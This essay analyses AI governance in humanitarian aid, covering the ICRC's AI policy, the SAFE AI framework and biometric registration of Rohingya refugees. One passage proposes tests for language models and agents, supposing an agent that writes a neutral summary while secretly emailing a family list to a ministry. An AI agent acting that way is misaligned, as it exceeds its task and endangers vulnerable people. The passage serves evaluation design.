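*Lost in digital translation* (2024) argued that the principles had become afterthoughts in aid agencies' decisions about technology and called for restoring them to their earlier role. Devidal recounts that when the ICRC began to map its own uses of AI, about 18 months before he wrote, it found the technology already embedded in information management and logistics. Some employees were experts, others could not see the basic risks, and the organisation had no common policy.

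Needs were growing while budgets stagnated, so it seemed irresponsible to staff not to use AI if it might help. But few of them understood it, and using it on people already in danger seemed just as irresponsible. Devidal identified three habits of thought that made the choice harder, and the drafters answered each of them.

The drafters concentrated on what humans do with AI, because people tended to argue about whether it would save or destroy the world. They started from a humanitarian problem and asked whether AI could help to solve it safely, whereas enthusiasts started from the technology and looked for a use. The ICRC's Stoll also described the drafters' approach in Devex's *An inside look at ICRC's AI exploration*. Devidal considered the common view that AI is just a tool, and good if good people use it, plainly wrong because technologies have political origins and military uses.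 The drafters therefore put neutrality and independence at the centre of the policy.

Devidal also pointed out that human rights law, data protection law and product liability already applied to AI, and that AI experts had agreed on a set of ethical principles. The drafters still had to translate these standards so that aid workers could discuss AI in language they already used. Merry's intermediaries did much the same for women's rights, and both groups risked making the standards too familiar.

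### What the policy took, changed and added

The policy's English title is *Building a Responsible Humanitarian Approach*, and its foreword, reproduced by The Living Library under the same title, describes a "purely humanitarian approach". A Persian edition, the ICRC's *ایجاد رویکردی بشردوستانه و مسئولانه* (2025), followed a year later. The policy covers all AI that ICRC staff use, including in partnerships. If a supplier adds AI to a product the ICRC already owns and changes the product's basic function, staff may have to assess it again. The policy does not cover AI used by armies, for which the ICRC has separately called for new rules.

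The ICRC describes its method as combining minimum international standards and adapting them to its own mandate. Its sources include UNESCO's Recommendation, the EU AI Act, and documents from China, the African Union, Latin America and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Because the ICRC has to work with all sides, it had good reason not to rely on European sources alone.

| Subject | General version | ICRC version |
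|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI | Justify the choice (UNESCO) | Use AI only where it is necessary and suited to a need defined beforehand; reject or stop it if safeguards are inadequate |
| Fairness | Avoid discrimination | Rank needs by scale and urgency; do not use a system whose biases staff cannot effectively prevent or reduce |
| Human oversight | Keep people able to intervene and responsible | Check data, models and outputs throughout a system's life; do not let AI endanger direct contact with people |
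| Transparency | Tell people about AI and explain its outputs | Tell affected people why, when and how the ICRC uses it, within the limits of safety, security and privacy |
| Accountability | Keep decisions traceable | Keep responsibility with the ICRC or the staff member; offer an alternative to AI, a way to complain and redress |
| Choice of supplier | No direct counterpart | Refuse suppliers closely tied to the military activities of a party to a conflict |

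The meaning of human oversight changed the most. Keeping a person in charge of a decision would satisfy the general principle even if that person were in Geneva and never met anyone affected. The ICRC also wants its staff to be physically present, because it regards contact and empathy as part of the aid. A chatbot that answered every question correctly could therefore be unacceptable if it replaced visits.

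Transparency became both stricter and looser. Devidal proposes that an organisation should probably not use an AI system if it cannot explain when, why and how it does so. But full disclosure can endanger people in a war, for example by revealing where the ICRC has collected information. The policy allows staff to withhold information for such reasons, and the ICRC judges when they apply.

The policy's bans closely follow the EU AI Act. The ICRC will not use AI that manipulates people by subliminal or deceptive means, exploits their age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour, sorts them by sensitive traits inferred from their bodies, or scores them on their social behaviour. It also will not use systems that predict crime from a personal profile alone, indiscriminately collect images of faces from the internet or security cameras, or recognise emotions. These are seven of the eight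 practices the Act originally prohibited. The eighth is live facial recognition by police in public places, which an aid organisation has no reason to carry out.

The ICRC made at least one of these bans broader. The EU Act prohibits emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, whereas the ICRC rules it out everywhere except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on predicting crime may have become narrower. The Persian edition exempts systems that improve humanitarian assessments, which is much wider than the EU's exemption for systems that support a human assessment already based on facts. This difference could be a translation error.

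ICRC staff may still use generative AI, forecasting and image recognition, and may let AI help them prioritise among people in need, if they first assess the risks and test the system. They may not enter confidential information into outside AI services that the ICRC has not authorised.

Enforcement is the weakest part. The ICRC calls its guidance aspirational and makes implementation depend on its operational and financial means. Its Digital Governance Board oversees compliance, so the ICRC is checking itself. Only the ICRC's data protection rules, which the AI policy supplements, bind the organisation. Anyone who believes the ICRC has broken those rules can complain through its Data Protection Office to its Data Protection Commission.

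A party to a conflict that no longer trusts the ICRC to be neutral can refuse to let it in. This gives the organisation a strong reason to follow its own supplier rule, but a refusal mainly harms the civilians behind the front line, and it may be based on a mistaken belief about the ICRC.

### An accurate translator from the wrong company

Suppose an ICRC delegate has to interview displaced families in a language none of the staff speak. A commercial AI service translates it well. The company encrypts the conversations, deletes them after an hour and has passed an outside security audit. The general principles on safety, privacy and transparency would give the delegate little reason to refuse the service, but the company also runs a data system for an army fighting nearby.

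Under the ICRC policy, the service fails on neutrality because of who runs it. Even if no data leaks, the families or the armed group that controls their camp may learn who operates the translator and conclude that the army is listening. They could then refuse the interview or send the delegate away, and an encryption certificate is unlikely to change their minds.

The service also threatens the ICRC's independence. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Principled and Accountable Use of Information and Communication Technologies in Humanitarian Action* (2026), a background paper for the Movement's Council of Delegates, warns that national laws can give authorities access to humanitarian data that some technology providers handle. A promise to delete recordings would be of little use if the company were legally ordered to keep them. The company's home government might also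 order it to stop serving the region, or the company might raise its price once the ICRC depended on the service.

The obvious alternative is an open-source translation model on the ICRC's own servers, and the policy encourages staff to explore such options where they are safe and adequate. The Movement's paper warns that they can involve considerable costs, security work and licensing problems. The open model may also translate worse. If a nurse misunderstood a symptom as a result, the ICRC would have protected its neutrality but compromised its principle of humanity. A human interpreter may be better than either model, although local interpreters can have ties to one side too.

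It is also hard to decide when a supplier's ties are too close. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all hold places on a US Defense Department cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. A strict reading of the policy could exclude all four whenever the United States is a party to a conflict, and few other companies offer comparable services. A loose reading could reduce the rule to a check on a company's reputation. An acceptable supplier may also later sign a military contract, so the ICRC would have to keep checking suppliers even when the software stayed the same.

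### Testing language models and agents

On 16 November 2026 the UN's information service ReliefWeb posted the guideline *From Principles to Practice – AI in Humanitarian Organizations*. *Guide CIRC* (2026), a short report from the French-language news site K-Pulse 360, names the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as the guideline's issuer. The guideline covers the alignment of large language models and of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Alignment means how far a system's behaviour agrees with chosen values, in this case the four humanitarian principles. *Guide CIRC* describes a method that builds on existing policies and helps aid workers explore, evaluate and improve a system's alignment, but it gives no test questions or pass marks.

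Each principle would need a different test. To test impartiality, an evaluator could give a model pairs of case notes that differ only in the applicant's nationality or religion and compare the urgency it assigns. The evaluator would also have to vary the level of need, because a model that rated every case as equally urgent would pass the comparison but be useless. To test neutrality, the evaluator could ask about a disputed territory in the languages of both sides and check whether the answers adopt either side's names and claims. To test humanity, the evaluator could write as a person in distress and check whether the model offers to bring in a staff member.

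An agent needs further tests because it acts as well as writes. It could produce a neutral summary of a displacement crisis and then email the list of families to a ministry. An evaluator would have to run it in a simulated office and check which files it opened and whom it contacted. Independence can hardly be tested by conversation. The evidence is in the hosting contract, the laws that apply to the host, and how long the organisation would need to switch to another model.

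Many people would object that the principles are too vague for this. In *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?*, Kapila (2026) argued that AI can make aid delivery more efficient but "cannot be coded to make moral choices". Sharpe's research seems to support the objection, because an evaluator cannot measure a model against a principle with no fixed meaning.

The supplier rule and the seven bans are a partial answer. A procurement officer can apply them without a complete theory of neutrality, although borderline cases will remain. They are not binding, but Kapila's point is less damaging here because they guide the choices of staff, not those of a model. The ICRC does not expect software to make moral choices, and its policy keeps responsibility for them with the organisation and its staff.

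When a principle guides a model's behaviour, its vagueness causes more trouble between organisations than within one. If a journalist asked an agency's chatbot who bombed a hospital, the ICRC might want it to give no opinion on blame, while a charity that considers speaking out part of its mission might call that answer a failure. Each can write clear examples for its own model, but a single score for "humanitarian alignment" would hide the disagreement. Anyone who writes a test to be shared across the sector has to state which version of the principle it uses.

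Training data may be a bigger obstacle than vagueness. In *How AI learns and what it misses*, Haas (2025) pointed out that much of the data used to train AI systems was never designed for humanitarian use, and argued that the resulting gaps can undermine all four principles unnoticed. Telling a model to be impartial does not teach it about a language or region that its training data barely covered. The model may serve people there less well even if its answers do not look biased, and evaluators will miss this unless they test it with material from the places where the agency works.

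### Evidence from practice

The ICRC has used AI in several ways since it adopted the policy. Staehelin (2025), in *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI*, describes a chatbot that helps staff find information and draft reports, and tests of AI for planning delivery routes. The most consequential use he mentions is image recognition that helps identify missing civilians and soldiers from photographs of documents, military identity tags and written reports recovered from war zones. A wrong match could give a family false news of a death. CADE's *International Red Cross sets guidelines for AI use* also describes a partnership with the Swiss university EPFL on Meditron, a project on AI for clinical decisions, and reports Stoll's caution about off-the-shelf tools that do not suit local conditions.

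These projects fit the policy's preference for starting from a problem, but they are weak evidence that the policy constrains anyone. Neither Staehelin nor Devidal names a supplier the ICRC turned down, a system it withdrew or a person who used the complaints procedure. The staff chatbot and the route planning are also back-office uses, which Devidal considers lower-risk. The provisions on opting out and redress matter most where AI affects people directly.

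The ICRC has at least looked beyond the usual suppliers. Staehelin told a technology conference in Wuzhen that China had become one of the ICRC's main procurement hubs and that the organisation was exploring Chinese AI. The ICRC then held a symposium in Beijing in December 2025, and its *Humanitarian challenges today are global, and so must be the solutions* (2026) describes the dilemmas the participants shared. Buying from rival powers makes an organisation less dependent on either, but it does not settle whether a particular Chinese or American company is acceptable in a particular war. The ICRC has also adopted a Technology Strategy that applies the principles of neutrality, independence and impartiality to its technology in general.

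The supplier rule is already weaker in documents for the rest of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. The ICRC's policy is to refuse companies closely tied to a warring party's military activities. Under the Movement's background paper of June 2026, the Movement "should take measures" so that its choices do not challenge its neutrality, and its members "may" examine a provider's involvement in conflict-related controversies. The accompanying draft resolution, *Principled and accountable use of information and communication technologies in humanitarian action* (2026), calls such decisions complex and asks for a balanced approach that takes account of cost, urgency and local capacity. Most of its clauses encourage, invite or call upon members to act. It would also create a working group, which could report to the Council of Delegates in 2028.

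There are practical reasons for the softer wording. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's web page *Principled and Accountable Use of Information and Communication Technologies in Humanitarian Action* reports more than 200,000 local Red Cross and Red Crescent branches, many with little or no reliable internet. A branch with two volunteers and a shared laptop cannot investigate a cloud company's defence contracts. It would need the ICRC or its national society to do that and publish the result. The draft does propose common guidance on procurement.

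The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Microlearning guide Ethical AI use and decision making in humanitarian work* (2026) reports that 75 percent of humanitarian practitioners regularly use AI tools for work, often without formal guidance. Parkinson (2026), in *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?*, found that individual use still exceeded what organisations were ready for. A delegate who pastes interview notes into a free chatbot bypasses all the ICRC policy's checks on choosing a supplier, and the people in the notes will probably never find out.

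## How SAFE AI adapts AI assurance to aid organisations

The ICRC wrote its AI policy for its own staff, and its board oversees the policy. Many aid organisations are too small to write and oversee their own, and a refugee may depend on several organisations at once, each with different rules or none. SAFE AI, the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI, is an attempt to give the whole sector one assurance procedure. Assurance means checking a system against an outside standard and producing evidence that others can inspect.

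Three organisations developed the framework: CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises; The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI; and Humanitarian AI Advisory. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) funded it and hosted a soft launch in March 2025, which ReliefWeb's *FCDO SAFE AI Roundtable* describes. Version 1.1 followed in May 2026. CDAC Network's project page, *SAFE AI*, lists version 1.2 (August 2026) as its replacement, with the same three risk tiers and four stages.

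In aviation, finance, food safety and pharmaceuticals, an outside body sets a standard, the company produces evidence that an auditor can use, and an independent body verifies it. *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) proposes bringing this pattern to aid organisations. In the foreword, two FCDO directors present the framework as an extension of the UK's domestic work on AI assurance. So far the framework supplies a standard and a format for the evidence, and it leaves independent verification to a second phase.

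### The case for a shared framework

McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve, three of the framework's five authors, published the argument for it in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* in March 2026. They contend that AI already determines who gets aid, while the sector as a whole has no structure for governing such decisions. They add that nobody has yet asked, on behalf of the people affected, what the AI is for, who approved it and by what standard.

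McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues also argue in *SAFE AI Framework* that individual agencies cannot fill the gap with their own policies. They give the example of a refugee whose data passes through several agencies. Every system that processes the data affects her, whether or not she sees it. An agency with an excellent policy could tell her about its own system but not about the others, and several systems could exclude her before any agency received a complaint.

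The problem became more urgent as donor funding fell sharply between 2024 and 2026. Agencies cut staff while adopting AI faster, partly to save money and partly through partnerships with technology companies.

This diagnosis comes from people who were about to publish a remedy, but other evidence supports it. Sandvik and Jumbert's research on donor policies and the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's figures on staff use both suggest that AI use has grown faster than the rules governing it.

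### Three tiers and four stages

Version 1.1 sorts each use of AI into a tier by its likely effect on people, regardless of the organisation's size. A team that is unsure which tier applies should choose the higher one.

| Tier | Typical use | Main requirements | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | Internal advice that staff can easily reverse | First part of the impact assessment, short Transparency Card | 1 to 2 days |
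| 2, enhanced | AI shapes priorities or targeting, with people overseeing it | Full impact assessment and card, technical assurance, some work with the community | 1 to 2 weeks |
| 3, high-risk | AI directly affects access to aid, protection or information | As in Tier 2, plus full co-design with the community, ongoing monitoring and probably outside specialists | Varies |

A project then goes through four stages. Each ends at a gate where the organisation decides whether to continue.

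1. In problem definition, the team describes the need in plain language without mentioning AI, considers other solutions, assigns a provisional tier and names a senior person who is responsible for the system. The first part of the impact assessment tests whether AI is the right tool.
2. In design, Tier 2 and 3 teams work with affected people, choose a type of model and complete the second part of the assessment. It asks who could come to harm, which languages the model handles badly, and whether a supplier could make the organisation look partisan.
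3. In development, the organisation negotiates contracts, builds or buys the system and tests it. The team that built the system should not be the body that approves its launch.
4. In deployment, the organisation tells the community what the system does and keeps monitoring it. Community-facing systems in the upper tiers need a formal review at least every three months, and someone should look through the outputs of generative systems every month.

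An organisation can legitimately stop a project at any gate. The framework lists six problems that are reasons to refuse AI if the organisation cannot fix them, including the lack of any route to redress and a project driven mainly by cost pressure or donor expectations. This list gives organisations a procedure for applying UNESCO's proportionality principle. Another of the six, a disproportionate impact on people who cannot opt out, could rule out many systems. A family that depends on an agency for food can hardly refuse the agency's software, so the agency would have to keep another way for people to get help.

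The Transparency Card is the permanent record of the project. It holds the system's purpose, suppliers, risks, test results, incidents and responsible staff, and the organisation updates it until the system is withdrawn. The short version should take less than an hour to complete.

Technical assurance checks whether the system works as intended, before and after launch. It uses seven characteristics of trustworthy AI from NIST, the US standards agency: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) turns these into questions for aid organisations and adds two about how affected communities tested the system and what changed as a result.

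Organisations also need an incident protocol before they launch anything in Tier 2 or 3. Staff log an incident as soon as they suspect one and inform the responsible senior person within 24 hours (48 hours in Tier 1). That person first protects the people at risk, if necessary by suspending the system or reversing its decisions, and then investigates. An independent reviewer joins the investigation of more serious incidents in the upper tiers. The organisation must then tell the community what happened and what protection is now in place. If an organisation records no incidents for a long time, it should check whether some are going unreported.

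### Four principles as decision criteria

SAFE AI turns the four humanitarian principles, which the ICRC used to set a policy, into questions that a project team must answer before the project can move to its next stage.

| Principle | Question | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | How much harm would an error do, and how much human oversight do dignity and well-being require? | Treat outputs as recommendations to an expert unless errors would do little harm |
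| Impartiality | Could language, missing data, poor connectivity or a misleading proxy exclude people, and could staff detect and correct it? | Stop if they could not |
| Neutrality | Could data, hosting or a supplier align the organisation with one side of a conflict, or appear to? | Justify and reduce the risk, or stop |
| Independence | Could the organisation still pause, change or withdraw the system? | Secure these powers by contract, or stop |

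SAFE AI adds the most to the principle of independence. Traditionally, the principle is mainly a defence against governments, donors and armed groups, but a software supplier can also make decisions for an agency. For example, a supplier might update a model overnight, leaving staff with a system that nobody in the agency has approved.

McElhinney and colleagues therefore want contracts to require notice of such changes and, for high-risk or community-facing systems, to let the agency defer an update until it has assessed the effects. The agency should also be able to leave the contract with its data in a usable format. A right-to-audit clause should let the agency or a qualified third party examine the model's documentation, the origin of its training data, its logs and its performance, during the contract and for a set period afterwards. A short clause is enough in Tier 1, but in the upper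 tiers it should also set how often audits take place and allow the agency to share the findings with sector-wide bodies.

The general AI principles do not provide these powers, but an agency has to persuade a supplier to grant them. The framework treats a refusal of the minimum contract terms as a reason not to buy. The full Transparency Card is more lenient and lets an agency proceed without audit rights once it has recorded the reason and referred the matter to its oversight body. McElhinney and colleagues accept that dominant suppliers may be unwilling to disclose what agencies need, and suggest that agencies put pressure on them together. A small charity with an ordinary chatbot subscription is unlikely to win any of these terms alone. It could run an open model on its own servers, but would then have to monitor and update it.

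SAFE AI is less strict about neutrality than the ICRC's supplier rule. An accurate AI translator from a supplier the ICRC would reject could still pass a SAFE AI gate if the agency acknowledged the trade-off, justified it and added safeguards. A stricter rule might not suit a framework for the whole sector, though, because some charities do not claim to be neutral in the Red Cross sense.

### Transparency as a right to know

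SAFE AI restates the general principle of transparency as a right to know that automation is involved in a decision, to understand how it shapes the decision, and to contest the result.

SAFE AI changes requirements as well as vocabulary. In the upper tiers, the agency has to inform the community before the system starts, in formats people can follow and through channels they already use. It should explain what the system does and does not do, who is responsible, and how to challenge a decision. McElhinney and colleagues propose testing the Transparency Card by asking whether a frontline worker could share it with someone during a routine conversation. If a supplier's update makes the system impossible to explain, the agency should treat that as grounds for pausing it.

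The right also belongs to people who never use the system. A man without a phone might lose a visit from an aid team because a model ranked his district low, and he would be entitled to know that a model influenced the decision. Communities also have a collective right to know whether different agencies' systems meet the same standard. No agency can satisfy that right alone, which is the best argument for a common card.

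The disclaimer in SAFE AI version 1.1 states that it creates no binding obligations, so it does not give refugees a right to an explanation that they can enforce against the agency. Complaints go through the agency's existing complaints system, or a joint one where agencies have set it up. Each agency decides how it will handle complaints about AI and describes this in its impact assessment. SAFE AI thus provides a place to complain, which the OECD text lacks, but in most cases the agency that receives the complaint will be the one that made the decision.

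The section of the full card marked for publication lists the hosting environment and which suppliers can access which data. Those entries help donors and residents hold an agency to account, but in a war they could also show a hostile group where to look for the data, a risk the ICRC took more seriously.

### The community as a second overseer

SAFE AI keeps the usual form of human oversight, in which staff can overrule the system, and checks whether this oversight works in practice. Reviewers look at how often staff challenge outputs, and if they rarely do, the agency must investigate causes such as time pressure or lack of authority. In Tier 3, the tools recommend adding a manual step that makes staff consider an output before using it, and asking them to explain briefly why they accepted or overrode it.

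The instructions for Tier 1 are less consistent. One entry makes human review optional, even for AI agents. Another, at most two pages later, assigns agents to a higher tier and requires a person to review every output before anyone acts on it.

The framework adds what it calls the community in the loop. A caseworker sees one recommendation at a time and may have no reason to doubt it. Residents may know that the list has left out households without registration papers, or that a translation has lost a "not". An override button doesn't help the caseworker reach people missing from the list, because they never appear on the screen.

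Full co-design is mandatory in Tier 3. According to McElhinney and colleagues, communities must have real influence over whether the agency builds the system and how it runs, including the authority to make the agency pause or stop it. If the agency cannot arrange this, it should not launch the system. Consultation without such influence is "participation washing", which looks like participation but transfers no power.

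The idea draws on focus groups with 193 people in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp and Kalobeyei settlement in December 2024. One participant said refugees had to be involved in decisions because they were the ones affected. The researchers also found that agencies had sometimes consulted residents and then ignored them. This is good evidence that residents want a say and have reason to distrust consultation, but the exercise was a pilot with no deployment, so it does not show that community oversight catches errors in a working system. The exercise also relied on trust that a local partner, FilmAid Kenya, had built over years.

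An agency responding to a sudden disaster will have no such trust. If it applied the rule strictly, it could not use Tier 3 systems in the first weeks, when the pressure to use them may be greatest. McElhinney and colleagues consider the framework best suited to crises where aid operations are already under way.

SAFE AI also leaves unclear who makes the final decision. The tools give communities the authority to stop a system, but under the main framework the accountable senior owner decides every outcome of monitoring, from continuing unchanged to shutting down. If residents wanted a system stopped and the owner wanted to keep it, each could cite a provision in their favour. According to the tools, the residents who take part may also differ from the people the system affects. An agency would need to settle both matters in writing before the launch, when it has less to lose by sharing power.

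### A food ration chatbot in each tier

Suppose an agency distributes food every month in a large camp and wants a chatbot about rations.

In its simplest form, the chatbot helps office staff find rules in the ration manual. It uses no personal data, and staff can check its answers against the manual. This is a Tier 1 use, and the paperwork takes a day or two. But if a help desk clerk starts reading the answers out to families, the chatbot affects the families' access to information and no longer belongs in Tier 1. Under the tools, internal use alone does not guarantee the lowest tier.

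A second version of the chatbot reads complaints about missed rations and suggests which distribution points a team should visit first. Staff still decide, but the chatbot influences their priorities and uses data from the community, so it falls into Tier 2. The agency must now complete the full assessment and technical assurance. It should test whether the chatbot gives complaints in a minority language lower priority. It should also consider people who do not complain, perhaps because they have no phone, since the chatbot might treat a lack of complaints as evidence that they have no problems.

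The third version answers families directly. A parent could ask whether she needs to bring her child's card, get a translation that drops a "not", and go home without food. This is a Tier 3 use, so residents have to help design the chatbot and test it in their own languages. Users must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI and to reach a person if something goes wrong.

The tools restrict automated advice in this tier to low-risk topics, such as office hours. A family's entitlement to food would not qualify. For more sensitive topics, the agency should provide fixed text that an expert has verified, and for dangerous ones, such as mental health, it should offer an alternative without AI. These limits leave mostly a menu of checked answers and a way to reach staff, which the agency could probably build without generative AI. Under the framework, deciding to do so would count as a success.

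An agency that dislikes this result might try to avoid mandatory co-design by describing its ration chatbot as a service for common questions. The Tier 2 examples include a chatbot that answers frequently asked questions on a programme's website, while community-facing chatbots are listed under Tier 3. The rule to choose the higher tier when in doubt should prevent this relabelling, but the agency itself decides whether it is in doubt.

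### Is SAFE AI a self-assessment?

McElhinney and colleagues insist that SAFE AI is not a self-assessment, in which an organisation defines good practice and then measures itself against its own definition. They argue that SAFE AI's standards come from outside the organisation and that its evidence takes a form outsiders can inspect and compare. Yet they also write that in the first phase organisations "monitor themselves", approve their own systems and decide whether to keep them. They call the framework a foundation for assurance rather than assurance itself.

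Both descriptions are accurate, because someone outside the agency wrote the procedure but the agency itself judges whether it has followed it. In accounting, a company's books do not count as audited just because the company kept them in the correct format.

Even the standard is only partly external, because the agency selects its own tier, performance measures and acceptable scores. The tools don't include a minimum set of tests for each tier or thresholds that reflect the consequences of errors in aid, which are both left to the second phase. Two agencies could therefore both follow SAFE AI correctly and launch the same ration chatbot with very different error rates. Anyone who compared their cards would at least see the difference.

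The first phase is still useful because a dated record of who approved a system, and on what evidence, makes it harder to deny responsibility later. It is also the time to negotiate audit clauses, since auditors can only use clauses that are already in the contract, and suppliers have the most reason to agree to them before the agency signs.

But a donor might come to treat a completed Transparency Card as evidence of protection in itself, as the judges in Edelman's research treated equal opportunity offices. The framework reduces this risk a little by not certifying anyone. Under the framework, donors should also ask whether safeguards work in practice, not just whether the documents are complete.

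The tools cite a May 2025 industry estimate that one thorough independent assurance exercise takes six weeks and costs £100,000 to £150,000. Most agencies could not afford that, and six weeks is far longer than the one or two weeks the framework expects a whole Tier 2 project to take. For Tier 2 systems on a tight budget, the tools suggest combining the supplier's evidence with the agency's own sample tests and a review by another agency or a university. Tier 3 systems are supposed to have independent verification whatever the budget, so until agencies can share the cost, small ones may have to ignore the requirement or give up the system.

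The second phase would create an independent audit body for the sector. Its audits would be free for organisations in the Global South and much cheaper than today's prices for others. In August 2026, CDAC Network still described independent assurance as the next step.

### What donors could enforce

Until an audit body exists, donors are the outsiders with the most power to make agencies comply. The framework shows them how to use it at five points:

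- When an agency applies for a grant, the donor asks for a plain description of the AI, its tier, and the community's involvement and consent.
- During design, it asks for the impact assessment and checks that the safeguards are concrete.
- During procurement and development, it looks at the card for audit rights and clear responsibilities.
- At launch, it asks for evidence that staff do override the system and that complaints reach someone who can act on them.
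- Afterwards, it looks for signs of harm, and can make further funding depend on a remedy or on shutting the system down.

A donor that did all this would turn a voluntary framework into a condition of funding, with a penalty for breach. But affected people would not gain a right they could use themselves, so they would depend on the donor to notice the harm and care about it.

Donors also have mixed motives, since those that want cheaper aid may not look hard for reasons to stop a system that saves money. The framework lists donor expectations among the pressures that lead agencies to adopt AI for the wrong reasons, and one expert consulted during its development expected funding cuts to bring much more detailed scrutiny of cost savings.

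In their foreword, the two FCDO directors call on other donors, UN agencies and aid organisations to align their expectations with SAFE AI, but they do not commit the UK to requiring it of the organisations it funds. CDAC Network is asking donors to write SAFE AI into their funding conditions. Its members' group, described in CDAC Network's *Community of Practice*, tests the tools and prepares common positions for talks with donors.

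The largest gap is in pooled funds, which combine money from several donors, and in grants that one organisation passes on to another. McElhinney and colleagues report that these funds and grants carry no conditions on AI governance, although they are the closest to affected communities. The local organisations that receive the money often hold the most detailed data about individual households and have the fewest staff to protect it.

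## Consent and fairness in refugee registration and aid targeting

Aid organisations collect much of their household data during registration, when staff record who people are so that they can decide who gets help. Agencies now rely largely on fingerprint matching to identify people, and some programmes rely largely on a formula to choose who receives aid. Taking fingerprints affects people's privacy and autonomy, which agencies usually protect by asking for consent. Choosing between poor families raises questions of fairness. The registration of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh put consent to a severe test, and a cash programme in Jordan did the same for fairness.

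### Registering the Rohingya

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in Myanmar, which effectively denies them citizenship. Since 2016 more than 800,000 have fled or been driven to Bangladesh. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018, and they began registering the refugees jointly that June. Staff recorded each family's members and place of origin and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Refugees over 12 received a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services.

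Bangladesh also used the data to arrange returns to Myanmar, which the two countries had agreed on in November 2017. It had to send lists of refugees so that Myanmar could check who had lived there. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh submitted at least 830,000 names by early 2021, along with biometric and other data. Myanmar cleared about 42,000 people for return. UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that from 2019 the data in them, including images of thumbprints, came from the joint registration.

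Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. All but one said that staff had told them to register for the card to get aid, and had not mentioned Myanmar before taking their data. One later noticed that someone had ticked "yes" in the box on his receipt about sharing data with Myanmar, without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one man who remembered being asked said he had not felt able to refuse because he needed the card. Twenty-one of the 24 later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all 21 went into hiding in other camps. Bangladesh had not forced any of the registered refugees back.

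UNHCR rejected the findings. Its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) describes a separate, express question about Myanmar, counselling in the refugees' own languages, and consent that staff confirmed at least twice. Families who refused received the same aid as everyone else. UNHCR also argued that the checks protected the refugees' right to return. That argument has some force, since most Rohingya have no papers proving they come from Myanmar.

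The accounts of 24 people, most of them on the list of those cleared for return, cannot show how many of the 830,000 understood the question, but some of the evidence does not depend on their memories. The receipt was only in English. In September 2018 a UNHCR officer said on a Rohingya radio programme that the Smart Card had nothing to do with repatriation, although the officer did mention that Bangladesh would give Myanmar limited information. UNHCR also acknowledged that it had carried out several risk assessments but not the full data protection impact assessment that its policy requires before such an agreement.

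UNHCR said that the vast majority of refugees had consented, but did not tell Human Rights Watch how many had refused. If almost nobody objected to sending their details to the government they had fled, many refugees probably did not understand the question or did not feel free to say no.

### Consent when refusal may cost food

UNHCR's own guidance says that consent is valid only if people have a genuine choice and can refuse without adverse consequences. Refugees formally had that choice about Myanmar, but the same official asked both questions in the same interview, and the family left with a card it needed to get food. Even a refugee who heard that the second question was optional had reason to doubt it, and could find out only by refusing and risking the family's rations.

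UNHCR's handbook on repatriation warns against linking registration with repatriation. UNHCR said the warning covers people signing up to return, not checks on whether they would be eligible. This narrow reading kept the rule but abandoned its purpose, which was to keep hungry people from agreeing to something they feared.

Vinck and Pham (2026), researchers at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, argue in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* that consent cannot offer a meaningful choice when people depend on the service and nobody can easily foresee how their data will be used. Zara Rahman, a writer on technology and rights, warned of both problems in 2017. In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, she recalls predicting that refugees would think their aid depended on giving biometric data, and that this data would be almost impossible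 to get rid of once an agency had shared it.

By 2025, some Rohingya refugees had to enroll their biometrics to keep receiving food aid. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reported that 300 to 400 families had lost their food aid after refusing fingerprints and iris scans. Many had lived in the camps since the early 1990s. The families said they had also lost cooking fuel and access to camp clinics, though UNHCR maintained that they could still get health care and education. UNHCR defended biometrics as a way to prevent fraud, distribute aid efficiently and keep donors' confidence.

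UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities*, written for the refugees, now states that those who refuse to let UNHCR and the government process their personal data may be deregistered and lose protection and assistance, depending on the circumstances.

Making registration openly compulsory is at least more honest than asking for consent that people cannot refuse. A tax office does not ask for consent either. But refugees then need other protection, mainly strict limits on what the agency collects, who can see it and for what purpose. Consent can still work for additional uses, such as sharing data with Myanmar, if refugees are asked about them on another occasion, when getting a card does not depend on the answer. Human Rights Watch recommended this separation, with a firewall between the databases and a way for people to withdraw their consent later.

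### Keeping the fingerprint on a card

Another option is to collect less data. Under a card-based system, a scanner turns a fingerprint into a numerical template, writes it to a chip on the person's card and keeps no copy. At a food distribution, a device compares the person's fingerprint with the template on the card. The ICRC chose this approach for aid distribution in its 2019 biometrics policy.

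| System | What staff can check | What a government could learn from the agency's records |
|---|---|---|
| Central biometric database | Whether this is the right person, and whether the same person has registered before under another name | The identity of anyone whose fingerprints it holds |
| Template stored only on a card | Whether this is the person who received the card | Names and family details, but no fingerprints |
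| Photo card without biometrics | Whether the face looks right | Names, photographs and family details |

The card protects less well against fraud because staff cannot search for people who have registered twice. Someone who loses a card also has to prove their identity again, which is difficult without other papers. A host government that wants a searchable database may not accept a system designed to prevent one.

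A card does not make consent free either, because a family that refuses one may still go hungry. But the family has much less to fear from agreeing, since the agency has no fingerprints to hand over. It could still hand over names and home villages, which were also on the lists that Bangladesh sent to Myanmar.

### UN immunity from data protection law

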